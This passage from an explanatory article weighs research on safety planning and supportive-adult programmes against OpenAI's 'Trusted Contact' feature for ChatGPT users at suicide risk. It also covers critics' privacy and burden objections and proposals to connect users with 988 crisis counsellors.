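The best-known study took place in nine emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Psychiatric News (2018) describes how Barbara Stanley of Columbia University and colleagues enrolled 1,640 adults who had come in with a suicidal crisis but didn't need to stay in hospital. Five departments provided safety planning and follow-up phone calls, while the other four gave their usual care. Over the next six months, 3.03% of the patients who had the intervention showed suicidal behaviour, against 5.29% of the others, according to Hoffman (2018), in *Safety Planning Intervention Linked to Reduced Suicidal Behavior,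 Improved Treatment Engagement*. The difference is

5.29 − 3.03 = 2.26 percentage points,

or about one fewer patient with suicidal behaviour for every 44 who received the intervention.

*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls the study by Stanley's team a randomised trial, but the team compared groups of patients at different hospitals. Those hospitals may have differed in other ways that affected the result.

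Another team, led by Ivan Miller, studied nearly 1,400 patients at eight hospitals. Brown University (2017), one of the institutions behind the research, reported that the intervention lowered the relative risk of a new suicide attempt by 20% and the total number of attempts by 30%. This study is a closer match for a setting in an app, because patients filled in the safety plan themselves. But according to Psychiatric News' *Emergency Department Intervention May Reduce Suicide Attempts in At-Risk Patients*, they also had an extra risk assessment and a year of check-ins from a trained adviser, who spoke to the patient, a person close to them, or both. The hospitals introduced the intervention in phases, so the study compared earlier patients with later ones.

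*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* reports a randomized trial. People in the safety-planning group averaged 1.06 suicide attempts per person per year of follow-up, compared with 2.35 in the group that received enhanced standard care. Yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in how soon a first suicidal event occurred (hazard ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.20). Perhaps the plans did more to prevent repeated attempts than a first one. A few people with many attempts could also account for much of the difference in attempt rates.

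In a pooled analysis of studies of adults, the risk of suicidal behaviour was 43% lower with safety planning (relative risk 0.57), but there was no significant effect on suicidal thoughts. House (2022), in *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, called the researchers "too sanguine" and argued that the field needed better studies of an approach that was "tempting to support on grounds of common sense". In their *Authors' reply*, the researchers accepted that his points were important but stood by their conclusions.

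The results for younger people are worse. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five studies of safety planning on its own and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or returns to hospital. The review rated their risk of bias as moderate to high, so it can't rule out a benefit.

Safety planning probably helps some adults, especially when combined with follow-up calls. But these studies tested several measures together, and a patient who did better may have benefited from the calls or the coping strategies without ever phoning a friend. The hospital patients had just been through a crisis, so their results support making a plan soon after one more directly than they support asking every new ChatGPT user to name a trusted contact.

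### When teenagers named supportive adults

The Youth-Nominated Support Team is closer to Trusted Contact, because choosing people is the main part of the programme. Psychiatric patients aged 13 to 17 named adults they wanted to support them after discharge from hospital, and staff then trained those adults.

*Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)* tested the first version of the programme by randomly assigning 289 adolescents to the programme plus usual treatment, or to usual treatment alone. After six months, it found no overall effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts. Girls who received the programme reported a larger fall in suicidal thoughts than other girls, but analysing only those who took part loses some of the protection against bias that randomisation gives.

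The second trial had 448 participants, 223 of them in the programme. Those 223 named an average of 3.4 adults each, from their families, schools and communities. The adults attended a session about the teenager's problems and treatment, the warning signs of suicide, and how to talk to and support an adolescent. Staff then phoned the adults every week for three months.

The early results were again weak. Among adolescents who had made several previous attempts, suicidal thoughts fell faster with the programme in the first six weeks, but the advantage didn't last. The programme had no effect on suicide attempts over the first year.

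*Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents* (King, Arango and colleagues, 2019) checked national death records 11 to 14 years after the participants' time in hospital. Thirteen people in the usual-treatment group (5.8%) had died, compared with two in the programme group (0.9%), a very large difference for three months of support. The hazard ratio was 6.62, but its confidence interval ran from 1.49 to 29.35, so the size of any effect is highly uncertain.

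The causes of death make the result harder to interpret. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019) counts three confirmed suicides in the usual-treatment group and one in the programme group, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Most of the other deaths were drug-related. Some of those may have been unconfirmed suicides, or the adults may have helped with problems other than suicide.

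Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that funds and assesses research, judged the trial well conducted but warned that the result could be a false positive. The researchers had measured several outcomes and hadn't named deaths from all causes as a main outcome beforehand. It is also odd that a programme with no lasting effect on suicidal thoughts in the first year should prevent deaths a decade later. The finding is a good reason to repeat the trial, but it is too uncertain to use for estimating how many lives an app setting might save.

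### What an app setting leaves out

Trusted Contact also has the user choose a supportive person, but it omits most of the help that came with that choice. No clinician asks about the last crisis or helps the user decide whom to name. A user can name only one adult, while the teenagers named more than three on average. The contact gets an invitation and some written guidance, but OpenAI doesn't describe anything like the weekly calls.

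The lack of regular contact may matter most. The teenagers' adults kept in touch whether or not anything had gone wrong, while a trusted contact might hear nothing for two years and then receive an alert. Users can arrange regular contact themselves, for example by agreeing to talk with a friend every Sunday, but the app doesn't arrange it for them.

Lighter support can still work. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* cites early research in which simple follow-up letters significantly reduced suicide deaths. Czyz, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an alert, sending text messages to parents after their children's emergency department visits. Twelve weeks later, the children whose parents received the texts had a lower rate of suicide attempts, with a hazard ratio of 0.23. The confidence interval, 0.06 to 0.96, only just excludes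 no effect, and the researchers called for a larger trial. The texts also coached parents after a known crisis, whereas an alert tells a contact about a possible new one.

Unlike all these programmes, Trusted Contact can reach people who never go to a hospital or see a therapist, and it can send an alert based on something the user wrote that evening. A clinician's safety plan helps only if the patient remembers it and picks up the phone. Only OpenAI has the data to start testing whether these advantages make up for the missing support.

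### The objections

Wilcox called the feature "a small step in the right direction" when she spoke to NPR in August. One of her objections was that nothing stops a person from using a different account that has no trusted contact. She is right, and the person could also use another company's chatbot. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to hold people to a decision they made when they were well. It matters less for somebody who is ambivalent, and who might let an alert go ahead even if they couldn't bring themselves to call someone. OpenAI could try to link a person's accounts, but more tracking would put off some of the people it hopes to enrol.

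Wilcox also worried that an unaccepted invitation could cause "additional interpersonal stress" and worsen the user's mental health. OpenAI lets the user invite someone else, but a person who already feels like a burden may take a refusal as proof and not ask again. This is another reason to offer the feature early, since a refusal is easier to bear on an ordinary day than during a crisis.

Her broadest complaint was that the feature puts the responsibility back on the user. OpenAI's best defence is that an adult should decide who hears about their mental health. But the company can leave that choice to users and still do more itself, by raising the subject and reminding them when an invitation is about to expire.

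The privacy objection, by contrast, is an argument for less intervention. Speaking of Suicide (2025), a website about suicide prevention, predicted that if ChatGPT began notifying the police, hotline staff or other people, "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it". It added that this could be a major loss for those who can't share their darkest thoughts with another person.

The prediction dates from August 2025, before Trusted Contact existed, and was about notification in general. An opt-in feature is much less threatening, because a user who wants no alerts can leave it off. The alerts also leave out chat text, which should help. Human review may not help, since it lets a stranger read the conversation.

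Users who do opt in could also start censoring themselves. A man who has named his sister might stop telling ChatGPT about his worst nights in case she hears of them. OpenAI's systems would then miss those nights, and she wouldn't be alerted. OpenAI could check for this by comparing how often its systems flag the same users' conversations before and after a contact accepts. A fall could mean either that people were feeling better or that they were holding back, and an anonymous survey of those users might help tell which.

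### A counsellor in the conversation

Wilcox would rather see OpenAI and similar companies work with crisis services such as 988. She suggested that when a user starts talking about suicide, a trained counsellor could join the conversation, ask what is going on and offer to help. According to Chatterjee's radio report, the counsellor would intervene right away.

This would fix several weaknesses of Trusted Contact. The user wouldn't need to have set anything up, risk a refusal or impose on a friend, and the counsellor would know how to assess suicide risk. Whiteside told Frances that she and other specialists had stressed in a letter to OpenAI and other chatbot companies that most suicidal crises are brief. A counsellor who joined within two minutes could help during a crisis that might be over before a contact saw an alert.

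Whiteside has proposed a gentler version that requires the user's consent. The chatbot offers to connect them with 988 and shares some calming steps while they are on the line. Bringing a counsellor into a private conversation unannounced is open to the privacy objection, and some users would close the app and not come back. People may also worry that the conversation will lead to a visit from emergency services. OpenAI tells users that helpline staff involve emergency services only in rare cases and try to work with the caller first, but a frightened person may not find "rare" reassuring. Some people would say no if asked for permission, but probably fewer than would leave if a counsellor appeared without warning.

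Staffing would be difficult either way. Suppose a tenth of the 1.35 million people who show explicit signs of risk each week are in the United States, and that a counsellor spends half an hour with each of them. That would take

135,000 × 0.5 = 67,500 hours a week.

If each counsellor could spend 25 hours a week in conversation, the service would need 2,700 of them, before allowing for false positives or quiet shifts. OpenAI already gives advice on what to do when a helpline is busy. Whiteside says chatbot companies should put some of their funding into services like 988, so that people are ready to take direct handoffs. OpenAI could also reserve live counsellors for the most urgent cases, but it would then have to identify them in minutes, and its current target for human review is under an hour.

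No company appears to have brought a 988 counsellor into a chatbot conversation. The nearest precedent is on social media. Whiteside's team worked with Facebook and Instagram on resources for users who posted about suicide. These gave coping steps, encouraged users to reach out to family and friends, and linked directly to the national lifeline. In 2017 Facebook also began letting people start a live chat with crisis organisations through Messenger. Users had to start the chat themselves, so it was closer to Whiteside's handoff than to Wilcox's counsellor stepping in.

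OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that it was exploring something similar, a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT, and warned that this would take time. The feature it released nine months later relies on a friend or relative instead.
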